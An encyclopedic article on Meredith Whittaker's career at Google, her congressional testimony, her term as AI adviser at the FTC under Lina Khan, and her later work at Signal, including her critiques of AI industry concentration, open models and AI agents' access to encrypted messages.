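# Meredith Whittaker as senior advisor on AI to FTC Chair Lina Khan

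## Google, the AI Now Institute and the walkout

Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, the nonprofit encrypted messaging service, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of artificial intelligence. From November 2021 until about September 2022 she was senior advisor on AI to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The post matters because one of the technology industry's best-known internal critics was advising the head of an agency that can investigate and sue AI companies, in the year before ChatGPT appeared.

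The FTC enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Congress created it in 1914, and up to five commissioners, including the chair, run it. Most of its action on data and AI relies on the FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The commission can compel documents and testimony, order companies to answer written questions for a general study, and bring a complaint before an administrative judge or go to federal court. It can also write rules against unfair or deceptive practices that it has reason to believe are prevalent, but only after a procedure that includes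 hearings. A senior adviser has none of these powers and can only persuade the people who do. During Whittaker's time at the agency, the law shielded commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired the commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

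The FTC uses the term "commercial surveillance" for the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people. In the debate over AI, "concentration" means that a few companies control the data, computing power and distribution that AI needs. While working at Google, one of those companies, Whittaker came to believe that commercial surveillance had led to this concentration. In a 2023 profile in TIME, she argued that the winners of the surveillance business had built up the resources that let them sell data-intensive technology as "intelligence" and take it into any market they liked.

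### From customer support to AI Now

Whittaker joined Google in 2006, soon after graduating from the University of California, Berkeley, with a degree in rhetoric and English literature. In Guy Kawasaki's podcast episode *Meredith Whittaker*, she says she worked in customer support with the title "Consumer Operations Associate". She learned about computing on the job, partly by asking questions of an office-mate, Brian Kernighan, who co-wrote the standard book on the C programming language. She later founded Google's Open Research group, which worked with academics and open-source developers on privacy, security and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). She also co-founded M-Lab, a worldwide network that measures the performance of internet connections and publishes the results as open data.

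Whittaker began to doubt AI around 2013, according to TIME, when Google was retraining its engineers in machine learning. She controlled a research budget, and someone pitched her a system to predict genocides. She wanted to know how the system would define a genocide, and what would happen if a prediction based on sloppy data influenced a real conflict. After reading more, she concluded that the technology depended on amounts of data and computing power that only the richest companies had.

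AI Now grew out of a 2016 symposium on the near-term effects of AI, which Whittaker led with Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and held with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The institute is usually said to have been founded in November 2017, when it opened publicly at New York University, but Whittaker (2019) dates it from 2016 in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*. Its researchers studied AI in criminal justice, health care, employment and education, and treated it as more a social problem than a technical one. In its 2017 annual report, the institute asked public agencies in such fields to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. In 2018 it published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, modelled partly on environmental reviews, which would require an agency to disclose a system and hear from the public before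 committing to it. Canada adopted the framework.

Much of the early work concerned bias, meaning systems that fail or penalise some groups more than others. By 2019 the emphasis had moved to the people and companies who own and deploy the systems. The clearest argument for this change is a case Whittaker presented to Congress that year. Since 2013 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used an algorithm to help decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. Academic researchers found that officials had adjusted it several times to restrain overly punitive agents, without success. In 2017 ICE altered it again so that it only recommended detention, and that year the agency detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. The Trump administration was also tightening detention policy at the time, so it is unclear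 how much of the rise the software caused. That rather supports Whittaker's point, because ICE could have rewritten an unbiased tool just as easily.

In the same testimony, Whittaker argued that the recent AI boom came mainly from data and computing power. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, had existed for decades. Start-ups mostly rented their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so an industry of many companies depended on a few large ones.

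### Maven and the walkout

In late 2017, a colleague told Whittaker about a contract Google had kept quiet. Under Project Maven, the company was building machine vision for the Pentagon's drone programme, to pick out objects in aerial footage. Whittaker says she wrote the protest letter that followed, and more than 3,000 employees signed it. Newspapers reported the protest in April 2018, and by 1 June Google had decided not to renew the contract. Whittaker has since spoken of getting Maven cancelled, which slightly overstates the outcome.

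A week after that decision Google published a set of AI Principles, including a promise not to build technology whose purpose contravened accepted principles of human rights. In August 2018 whistleblowers revealed Dragonfly, a censored version of Google's search engine for the Chinese market, and human rights organisations said it broke the promise. Google appears to have dropped Dragonfly after more staff protest and a public outcry, but, as Whittaker complained to Congress, it never explained how the work had gone on under its own principles.

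The walkout was triggered by a *New York Times* report in late October 2018 that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package after an accusation of sexual misconduct, which Rubin denies. Whittaker told Kawasaki that anger first spread on a mailing list for mothers at the company, where someone worked out that a contractor on the minimum wage would need about 3,000 years to earn as much. Seven core organisers, including Whittaker, put the protest together in under three days. On 1 November staff left their desks at around eleven in the morning local time, starting in Singapore and continuing west across time zones. About 20,000 people took part, most for roughly half an hour.

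The organisers made five demands, and Google's answers to them were uneven:

| Demand | Response |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration, which sends employees' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Met in February 2019, for all employee disputes |
| Publish a transparent report on sexual harassment | Partly met: Google produced an internal report |
| Create a clear, inclusive process for reporting misconduct | Partly met: Google promised improvements |
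| Commit to ending inequality in pay | No specific commitment; Google restated older diversity goals |
| Have the diversity chief report to the chief executive, and appoint an employee representative | No specific commitment |

TIME later wrote that Google "acceded to employee demands" on both harassment and military work. For the walkout that is too generous.

Whittaker concluded from these two years that better arguments would not have changed Google's decisions, a view she carried into her later career. She had given talks on the harms of AI inside and outside the company, and told Kawasaki that people clapped at the end "but then the decisions don't change". A public company answers to its board for growth and profit, and in her view a chief executive who proposed giving up billions on moral grounds would lose the job. So she turned from persuasion to organising. The events at Google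 fit her view fairly well. The Maven decision came within two months of the public protest, and forced arbitration ended less than four months after the walkout. But these concessions left Google's business as it was, and Google did not meet the demand for an employee representative, which would have given staff a lasting share of power.

### The departure

Whittaker left Google in July 2019, "after thirteen years" (Whittaker, 2020, *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*). News reports from that month also announced the departure. Some biographical summaries incorrectly give the year as 2018.

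The reason she left is disputed. In April 2019 Whittaker and another walkout organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them. By then Whittaker had joined the staff who objected to Google's choice of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, for a new AI advisory council, which the company soon cancelled. Whittaker said managers changed her duties until the only job they offered her was administering budgets for the open-source office, with no room for her AI research. She told Kawasaki that labour lawyers call this constructive termination, in which an employer makes a job unacceptable and waits for the employee to resign. Google denied retaliating. By July four of the seven core organisers had left Google.

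When Whittaker joined the FTC, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published a rival account, *FTC Appointee Was Pushed Out of Google for Political Activism*, drawing on internal reviews it had obtained. In the reviews, managers repeatedly warned Whittaker to concentrate on her assigned work. After several critical reviews in the first quarter of 2019, Google asked her to take a more limited role. When she listed AI Now as her main contribution, one manager objected: "This isn't her job at Google." Another judged her impact on AI bias inside the company "nonexistent", if not negative. The article wrongly puts the walkout in 2019, gives the military contract as its cause and describes AI Now as Google's institute. These errors are a reason to be careful with its framing, but they do not make the quotations false.

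In both accounts, Google offered Whittaker a smaller job and she left instead of taking it. They differ over Google's motive, and the timing does not settle the question. The Washington Free Beacon places the critical reviews in early 2019, after the walkout, so managers could have written them to punish an organiser or because they had long resented paying for work done at a university. Reviews from before November 2018 would help to distinguish these explanations, but the article dates none of its material that early. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour disputes, accused Google of firing staff to suppress workplace activism. That complaint concerned other employees, so it makes Whittaker's account somewhat more plausible but does not directly support it.

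### Testimony to Congress

Whittaker testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June 2019 as co-director of AI Now, while still a Google employee. Jack Clark, then of OpenAI, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League also testified, according to *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a notice from COSSA, a consortium of social science associations.

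Whittaker's main subject was secrecy. Companies treated even the existence of a contract as confidential, and their own engineers often did not know where their work would be used. In Arkansas, the software that set home-care hours for chronically ill Medicaid patients contained an error that left some of them unable to reach food or turn over in bed. Legal Aid lawyers uncovered the error through a lawsuit and an audit of the system. Whittaker argued that corporate ethics codes did not solve the problem, since she knew of none with public enforcement or clear consequences for a breach. She saw insiders as the remaining check, so she asked Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers and for conscientious objectors, meaning employees who refuse to work on a project they think is wrong. She also asked it to require impact assessments from both government and business, to make companies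 waive trade secrecy where it blocks oversight, and to make them disclose the name and vendor of any system used in decisions about consumers.

The second appearance, on 15 January 2020, was before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and dealt with facial recognition. Researchers had shown that commercial systems made more mistakes on Black women and several other groups, but Whittaker argued that making them more accurate would not solve the main problem. She said that employers, landlords and police use the technology on people with less power, often without telling them, and that a more accurate system gives its users more control. She cited IBM, which had used New York police camera footage to develop software for searching for people by skin tone, and a Brooklyn landlord who wanted to replace key fobs with face scans in a building where he had already used video to harass tenants.

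The claim that bias is secondary rests on only part of her evidence, the cases in which the technology does what its buyer wants. Much of the testimony lists errors that better software would reduce: police trials of the technology in London that were wrong 96 per cent of the time on average, a student falsely matched to a bombing suspect, and transgender drivers locked out of their Uber accounts.

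Her case against relying on audits was more technical. An audit usually runs a system on a fixed set of test images and scores the results, so the score means little if the images do not resemble the people the system will be used on. For years the field's benchmark was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of some 13,000 news photographs in which 77 per cent of the faces were male and 81 per cent light-skinned. A system that mainly recognised white men could score very well on it. But collecting more varied faces means gathering biometric data from people with good reason to distrust surveillance, and even a good accuracy test cannot settle whether a landlord should have the system at all. Whittaker called standards a step in the right direction, but warned that weak ones would become "checkbox certification", which lets a vendor advertise a product as safe and fair whatever the customer does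 with it.

She concluded that Congress should halt the use of facial recognition in sensitive settings such as policing, schools, housing and employment until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulation was in place. The halt would cover private firms as well as government, because the two were hard to separate. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, for example, already had partnerships with at least 400 police departments. She also wanted to ban the use of affect recognition, software that claims to read emotion or character from a face, in any important decision about a person's life.

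Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued the opposite at the same hearing. Castro (2020) called bans and moratoriums misguided and warned that even narrow ones could have unintended effects, because so many ordinary products contain the technology. He wanted Congress to improve oversight and accountability instead. The disagreement depends on whether oversight can control who uses a system and on whom, or only how often it errs. Whittaker used her examples to make a fair case that in 2020 it did neither, which supports the pause she asked for better than it supports a lasting prohibition.

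One of Whittaker's smaller proposals was to apply truth-in-advertising law to claims like those of StoneLock, which supplied the Brooklyn system. StoneLock had claimed that its product was free of the racial and gender bias found in its rivals' products, but according to Whittaker it never produced evidence. She named the FTC as an agency that could enforce the law.

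## The FTC term, November 2021 to September 2022

On 19 November 2021 the FTC announced that Whittaker would join its Office of Policy Planning as "Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair". Two colleagues from AI Now came with her: Amba Kak, who had worked on the regulation of biometrics, and Sarah Myers West, who studied the history and political economy of the technology industry. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, became Khan's senior adviser on technology. The four were to work with the agency's technologists in what the FTC called an "informal AI Strategy Group", which it later said included its first AI advisers. Whittaker, Kak and Myers West all came from AI Now and shared much of its outlook, so Whittaker's influence is hard to separate from that of the other two.

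The group could only advise. Khan could hire Whittaker without asking the other commissioners, as the chair can for most FTC staff, but acting on Whittaker's advice usually required a majority of the commission. Khan had no dependable majority for the first six months, because the commission had two Democrats and two Republicans until Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat with expertise in facial recognition, took the fifth seat in May 2022. The two documents from this period that matter most for AI came out that June and August.

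The terms of Whittaker's employment are not entirely clear. Before the announcement, The Information, a technology news site, cited one unnamed person in reporting that the FTC would probably hire her full time. The agency's release gave neither hours nor pay. The terms matter because the FTC was also using unpaid outside experts. According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), that programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls, and the agency recruited people without uniformity or transparency.

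Republican senators then asked Khan whether unpaid consultants were making policy. In a reply that Khan signed, the FTC said they were not. It said the Office of Policy Planning had nine unpaid consultants and experts, and named two consultants who had advised the chair directly, John Kwoka and Spencer Waller. It did not name Whittaker with them, although her title also made her an adviser to the chair. This suggests that she was not an unpaid consultant, but the evidence is weak because other consultants in the same office reported to different managers.

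According to the reply, the outside experts wrote memos, summarised technical research for the lawyers on a case and questioned engineers at companies under investigation. Whittaker's work may have been similar, but the announcement said only that the group would provide "insight and advice on emerging technology issues".

The September 2022 end date is inferred from when Whittaker became president of Signal, because the FTC does not seem to have announced her departure. In a 2023 interview, she said she had been on Signal's board "for a number of years", which probably covers her whole FTC term. Her biography in the FTC's announcement of her appointment does not mention the board seat. Signal competes with WhatsApp, and during her term the FTC was suing Meta, partly over its acquisition of WhatsApp. Nothing suggests that Whittaker worked on the case.

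### The report on online harms

In a 2021 law, Congress told the FTC to study how AI might identify, remove or otherwise address a long list of online harms, including scams, fake reviews, bots, drug sales, sexual exploitation, harassment and election misinformation. It also asked the agency to recommend laws that would advance this use of AI. In its report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, published on 16 June 2022, the FTC instead urged lawmakers to exercise "great caution" about relying on the technology.

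Part of the reasoning was technical. A detection tool typically learns from examples that people have sorted into categories. It makes mistakes if the examples don't resemble the material it is used on, if people sorted them badly, or if a new kind of abuse appears. It can also miss context, since a threat and a news report quoting it may contain the same words. According to a summary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses, the FTC accepted that AI was effective where detection needs no context, as with child sexual abuse images and illegal goods for sale, but found that it had not significantly reduced online harms overall. These findings concern the tools of 2022. Language models have since become much better at interpreting context, so this part of the report is more out of date than the rest.

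The FTC's other reasons would apply to better tools too. A system can reproduce its developers' biases, discriminate against protected groups or block lawful speech. It also needs a lot of data, and the FTC observed that making it more accurate can require more invasive surveillance. In 2020, Whittaker had made nearly the same point to Congress about facial recognition. Large platforms were already using AI against online harms, so the FTC suggested that Congress consider legal frameworks to stop the tools from causing further harm.

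The commissioners voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress. Both Republicans had objections, though neither rejected the advice to be cautious. Christine Wilson had concerns about some passages, such as the discussion of misinformation, but agreed that Congress should not mandate AI tools, according to JD Supra's *The 13th Public Commission Meeting*. Noah Phillips voted against the report, arguing that the FTC had not carried out the study Congress ordered. He called the work "a kind of literature review", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms...* (2022). He wanted interviews or surveys of the companies that use AI against these harms, and a serious comparison of costs and benefits. He also complained about how often the FTC cited itself.

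Khan (2022) described the research differently in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, thanking staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners". Both accounts could be true if the staff spoke mostly to officials and researchers and seldom to companies. In that case Phillips's complaint was fair, because the companies running these tools have much of the evidence on how well they work, even if they also have reasons to overstate it.

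There is little evidence that Whittaker helped produce the report. Khan credited Michael Atleson, an FTC lawyer, as its main author, and the acknowledgements list Kak, Myers West and Sylvain but not Whittaker. Her best-documented contribution is her 2019 testimony to Congress, which the report cites and which she gave more than two years before she joined the agency. She may still have commented on drafts through Khan's office, which the acknowledgements would not necessarily show.

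### Two enforcement cases

The FTC also acted in two cases that fit Whittaker's concerns about data and market power, but the timing makes it unlikely that she shaped either much.

In March 2022 the agency settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that the company's Kurbo app had collected personal information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission, in breach of COPPA, the children's privacy law. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built with them. Without this last remedy, known as model deletion, a company could erase unlawfully collected data but keep a product that the data had improved. The FTC had already used model deletion against Everalbum, a photo app developer, in a settlement it finalised in May 2021, before Khan or Whittaker arrived.

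The second case concerned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which had agreed in 2020 to buy the British chip designer Arm for $40 billion. Many of Nvidia's competitors license Arm's designs, and the FTC argued that the deal would give Nvidia the means and the incentive to hold them back. All four sitting commissioners voted to sue on 2 December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. This was a success against concentration in the hardware that AI needs. But the vote came 13 days after the FTC announced Whittaker's appointment, and staff spend months preparing a merger case of this size.

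### The commercial surveillance rule

On 11 August 2022 the FTC took a first formal step towards a general privacy rule by issuing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR), *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). An agency uses an ANPR to ask the public questions, and the notice binds nobody.

In much of the notice, the FTC argued against relying on consent. Companies usually justify collecting data by saying that users agreed to it. The FTC replied that people need online services for ordinary life and so have little choice about the terms. It added that most do not understand what happens to their data after collection, and few have time to read the privacy notices for every device and app. The agency concluded that, given the scale of these practices, "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant". The argument matters legally because a company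 could otherwise say that its practices are not unfair, since users can avoid any injury by declining the terms.

The notice contained 95 questions. The FTC asked how common errors in automated decisions were, whether companies could prevent them, and whether a rule should restrict automated decision systems. It also asked how widespread algorithmic discrimination by race, sex, age and similar categories was, how the agency should measure it, and whether to bar any system that discriminated, regardless of the data the system used. Other questions covered harms that people cannot easily notice or quantify, and whether the FTC's past enforcement had dealt adequately with indirect harms such as psychological harm and damage to reputation.

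The procedure that followed was slow by design. Under a 1975 law, the Magnuson-Moss Act, the FTC must publish an advance notice and then a proposed rule, take comments, and offer hearings before it can issue a final rule. Companies may then challenge that rule in court. The FTC must also show separately that each practice it regulates is prevalent. *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, a legal analysis from the time, predicted that the process would take many years and might outlast Khan's term, which it did.

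The commission approved the notice 3–2, with Phillips and Wilson against. Phillips objected that it treated the FTC as a legislature. Wilson feared that it would give opponents an excuse to stop the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill then before Congress. Outside critics focused on the notice's breadth. Gans and Hausknecht (2022), in *FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking*, argued that the definition of commercial surveillance covered virtually any data activity, and that "consumer" now included businesses and workers. Six weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had strengthened the case against the notice in *West Virginia v. EPA*, when it required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance.

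The critics had a stronger case against a rule as broad as the notice than against any privacy rule. Congress has expressly allowed the FTC to define unfair or deceptive practices by rule, but it requires the agency to do so "with specificity". A lawful rule would therefore have had to define particular practices and omit most of what the notice covered. The FTC may have intended to narrow the scope this way, since the purpose of an advance notice is to find out which practices deserve a rule.

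No court considered the question, because the FTC never proposed a rule. The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say* described a plan centred on data security, collecting only the data a service needs, and accountability for algorithms. In May 2024 the Federalist Society's *Return of the National Nanny or Restoration of the Cop* also treated a proposal as imminent, but Khan left office without publishing one. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" rule among those likely to affect small businesses, but the same list in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in August, omits it. The agency does not appear to have formally withdrawn the rule, but it has in practice abandoned it.

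There is again little evidence of Whittaker's role. The FTC had put a commercial surveillance rule into its regulatory plan by 10 December 2021, three weeks after announcing her appointment, according to Privacy In Focus' *An Avalanche of Rulemakings* (2022). That plan already covered lax security, intrusive surveillance and discrimination by algorithms. Whittaker could have influenced the questions over the next eight months, but she is unlikely to have originated the project. Sylvain is the only member of the AI Strategy Group listed among the notice's staff contacts.

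### Opposition inside and outside the agency

In the 2023 interview, Whittaker said she had arrived at the FTC without illusions, having talked to federal agencies and congressional staff for years, but that the job taught her "how fierce the opposition was". She said hostile articles appeared as soon as her appointment became public, and similar attacks inundated Khan's office. She blamed technology lobbyists, the Chamber of Commerce and some FTC staff who, she said, hoped for a comfortable job as a company's general counsel and did not want their names on anything that looked anti-business. She thought the agency had "great vision" but that its machinery was difficult to operate under such conditions.

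Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, criticized the appointments, telling the Washington Free Beacon that Khan, Whittaker and Commissioner Slaughter shared "an obsession with using antitrust to shape progressive policy". Former colleagues told the site that Whittaker had inflated her credentials, saying she had no formal training in AI and had done no peer-reviewed research. The FTC's biography of her lists no technical degree, which is consistent with the point about training. Lack of training is a weaker objection to an adviser on the business of AI, where more than a decade at Google was relevant experience, than it would be to someone hired to test models.

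Her claim about the motives of FTC staff is harder to accept. Some government lawyers do move to the companies they once regulated, but Whittaker gave no names or examples, and career staff had other possible reasons to resist. Khan was bringing outsiders into the policy office while the agency, according to its inspector general, had poor controls on what its unpaid experts could do. Employees could reasonably have disliked that whatever their career plans. Staff resistance also does not explain the fate of the surveillance rule very well. The statutory procedure was enough to make it slow, and the 2024 election then replaced the people who wanted it.

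### What later leadership kept

Andrew Ferguson became chair in January 2025 and reversed some of Khan's work. Within days the FTC ended five requests for public comment, including one on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices. Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Pulls Five Biden-Era Actions From Public Comment* (2025) that Bedoya accused Ferguson of shutting the public out. In December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. The next month the head of its consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

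The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) blames the previous administration for "overactive rulemaking". A federal court in Texas had already blocked one of that administration's rules, Khan's ban on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, before it could take effect in 2024. The FTC later gave up its appeal. The ban relied on the agency's power over unfair competition, so its defeat does not show that a privacy rule would have failed.

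In the same statement, the FTC announced that it was rescinding its 2023 policy on biometric information, which it said discouraged innovation and went beyond existing law. This is perhaps the reversal closest to Whittaker's interests. When Khan hired the AI Now researchers, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) suggested that the agency would pay more attention to technologies like facial recognition. The agency did so with the 2023 policy, eight months after Whittaker left for Signal.

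Enforcement has survived better than rulemaking. Ferguson's FTC prefers established statutes such as COPPA to new theories of unfairness, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, but it has remained active on AI, data security and children's privacy. The WW case, which rested on COPPA, would fit these priorities. The law-firm analysis *FTC Oversight Hearing* noted in 2026 that companies can still expect the agency to examine their claims about their AI products. Ferguson has even returned to surveillance pricing, and at that hearing he described work on a possible policy statement about when companies must disclose that they use personal data to set individual prices.

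The FTC is also studying AI chatbots, using its power to demand information from companies. In June 2026 Ferguson said the results could give Congress evidence for laws on companion chatbots and would inform the agency's own enforcement (Miller and Swift, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026).

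## Signal and the criticism of concentrated AI

Whittaker became president of Signal on 12 September 2022. The post was new, and she shared leadership with Brian Acton, who had co-founded WhatsApp and later the Signal Foundation, and who stayed on as chief executive. Whittaker (2022), in *A Message from Signal's New President*, said she would work on strategy, financial sustainability and public communications. She had been on Signal's board since 2020, including throughout her FTC term.

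Whittaker called Signal "core infrastructure" and said that years of studying the surveillance business had prepared her to help build technology that rejects it. She said that business had produced a growing amount of AI that depends on data about people, and she called this AI "surveillance derivatives". The FTC had opened its commercial surveillance rulemaking a month earlier, but at Signal she could work on an alternative without waiting for a rule.

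### Paying for a messenger without selling data

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. The organisation cannot sell what people write because it cannot read it, and it stores very little else about them. In November 2022 Whittaker told Fortune that she was leaning towards asking users for $3 or $5 each. Collecting donations took extra work because Signal wanted a payment system that would not store donors' names or card details.

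The foundation's tax filings give a fair idea of the results. ProPublica's *Signal Technology Foundation* collects them up to 2023, and Siviq, a site with data on nonprofits, reproduces the one for 2024. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Year | Donations | Fees and royalties | Total revenue | Expenses | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 33.1 | −20.4 |
| 2022 | 23.4 | 2.2 | 26.1 | 30.5 | −4.4 |
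| 2023 | 22.7 | 11.5 | 35.8 | 35.8 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 21.8 | 6.4 | 29.4 | 38.0 | −8.6 |

Donations more than doubled in 2022 and have fallen slightly each year since. The 2024 deficit came mostly from a drop in fees, which that year's filing describes as licensing without naming the licensees. WhatsApp and Google Messages both use Signal's encryption protocol, so some of the fees may come from the industry that Signal presents itself as an alternative to.

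Donations covered about 57 per cent of costs in 2024. Over the years, Signal has made up much of the shortfall from reserves that came largely from Acton, who had lent the foundation about $105 million by the end of 2018, interest-free and repayable in 2068. The foundation's total assets fell from $100 million at the end of 2018 to $31 million at the end of 2024. It was not about to run out of money, as its cash and investments fell by only about $4 million in 2024, to $27 million. The fall was that small partly because some expenses were accounting entries rather than cash payments, and partly because the foundation sold other assets.

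*Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (Whittaker and Lund, 2023) sets the goal of funding Signal almost entirely through small donations, so that it would not depend on any single funder. Signal is still some way from that goal. Acton is also the foundation's only member, with the exclusive right to elect its directors, so Signal's independence from investors depends to an uncomfortable degree on one wealthy founder.

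About half of Signal's spending goes on staff. As of 2023, infrastructure cost around $14 million a year, including $6 million for the texts and calls that verify new users' phone numbers. Protecting privacy adds to these costs. Signal lets people discover which of their contacts use the app without showing Signal their address books, and at its peak this feature needed nearly 600 servers, which cost more than $2 million a year. Better algorithms and hardware later cut the number of servers to about ten.

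Signal rents most of this capacity from the companies Whittaker criticises. In 2024 it paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft $5.7 million for cloud hosting, about 15 per cent of its spending. Whittaker and Lund explain that only a few of the largest companies can afford their own data centres around the world. Encryption prevents the cloud providers from reading messages, but it does not protect Signal if they raise prices or end a contract.

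Signal is good evidence that a messenger with many millions of users can run on about $38 million a year without selling data. It is weaker evidence that users will pay for one. We can infer little from it about whether an AI company could do the same, since delivering messages costs far less than training a leading model.

### From advertising to AI

Whittaker's argument about concentration begins with the commercial internet of the 1990s. Companies gave services away and sold advertising. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so companies collected as much information about their users as they could. Services like social networks also become more useful as more people join them, which helped a few companies win most of the users.

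The advertising companies built enormous data centres to handle the data, and their profits paid for more. Whittaker had told Congress that data and computing power set off the AI boom. The companies already had both when it began, along with billions of customers to whom they could offer the results. In Whittaker's view, AI therefore extended their existing power and gave them a new reason to gather data.

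Her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture", in the magazine *Interactions*, applied this to research. Academics who work on large AI systems need resources that the companies control, so the companies can influence which questions researchers study, including questions about harm. Whittaker compared this with the US military's influence on science during the Cold War. She also doubted that a proposed national research cloud would help, because the government would probably rent it from the same companies.

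The argument is weakest on data. Developers trained language models mostly on books and public web pages, which advertising companies could obtain without spying on anyone. The surveillance business probably mattered more as a source of money, data centres and customers. "Surveillance derivatives" is a good description of software that scores people on their purchase histories, but less so of a chatbot.

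Recent spending supports the argument about computing power. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely in data centres, and hardly anyone else can match this. Whittaker called the sums "eye-watering" in an interview for *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025). She thought the need to justify them to shareholders was pushing companies to release products before their security teams had done their work.

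Anthropic and OpenAI fit Whittaker's claim less easily. Neither started with an advertising business or a large stock of personal data, yet both make leading models and earn most of their income by selling access to them. But they needed investment and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google to do so. This suggests a narrower version of her claim, in which the older companies profit from controlling resources every competitor needs but don't necessarily control the best models.

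Another complication is Confer, a private chatbot run by Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal and was its chief executive until early 2022. According to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, Marlinspike says that only users can read their chats. He contrasts this with ordinary chatbots, whose makers store conversations for training and analysis, and he thinks the big AI companies could build a private service too. If he is right, AI does not require surveillance of its users, and companies that surveil them do so by choice. The argument about computing power still applies, because a private chatbot also needs a capable model and the chips to run it.

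### Whether open models help

Governments and smaller companies often hope that "open" AI will reduce the dominance of the largest companies. "Open" usually refers to open-weight models, which developers publish so that others can run and modify them. Whittaker, David Widder and Sarah Myers West, her former colleague at AI Now and the FTC, examined this hope in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They considered what openness could change about each component of AI (models, data, labour, development software and computing power).

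The paper found that openness has real benefits, since outsiders can inspect an open system to some extent, reuse it and build on it. But companies use the word "open" for very different things. Some release only a model, while a few projects also publish their training data and code. Even the most open system needs expensive computing power, and developers mostly build with software frameworks that came from Meta and Google. The paper concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power. It analyzed how AI systems are built and promoted but did not measure market shares or prices, so it cannot show how much competition open models create.

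Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, repeated the argument for governments worried about depending on American or Chinese technology. She accepted that a company may need an open model to keep confidential data on its own premises. Signal uses a small one, which runs entirely on the phone, to find and blur faces in photographs. She objected to the further claim that such models spread power, since they leave the large companies with their infrastructure, reach and ability to set standards.

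Strong open-weight models from China are the best test of this so far. Some come from platform giants such as Alibaba, which fits Whittaker's argument, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Users still need chips and rely on someone else to train the next version. However, a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, and customers who can switch to one can better resist a price rise. Whittaker probably gives too little weight to this bargaining power, which can exist even if data centre ownership doesn't change.

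### An agent that buys the presents

Since 2025 Whittaker has concentrated on AI agents, systems that act for a user across apps and accounts. Her clearest example comes from a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, described in The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that Microsoft's Copilot would be able to do people's Christmas shopping after following their family group chats to learn who wanted what. Whittaker listed the access this would require. Suppose the family uses Signal:

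| What the agent does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Learns that a sister wants a tent | The family's Signal messages |
| Checks when the family will meet | The calendar |
| Compares tents and places an order | The browser |
| Pays and has the tent delivered | A credit card and home address |
| Asks a brother for his shoe size | Permission to send messages in the user's name |

When the sister mentions the tent, her phone encrypts the message. Signal's servers pass on a scrambled version that neither Signal nor Amazon can read, and each relative's phone decrypts it and displays it in plain text. An agent that reads the screen gets that plain text too. If it then sends the text to a company's servers to work out what to buy, a third party receives a message that the sister encrypted only for her family.

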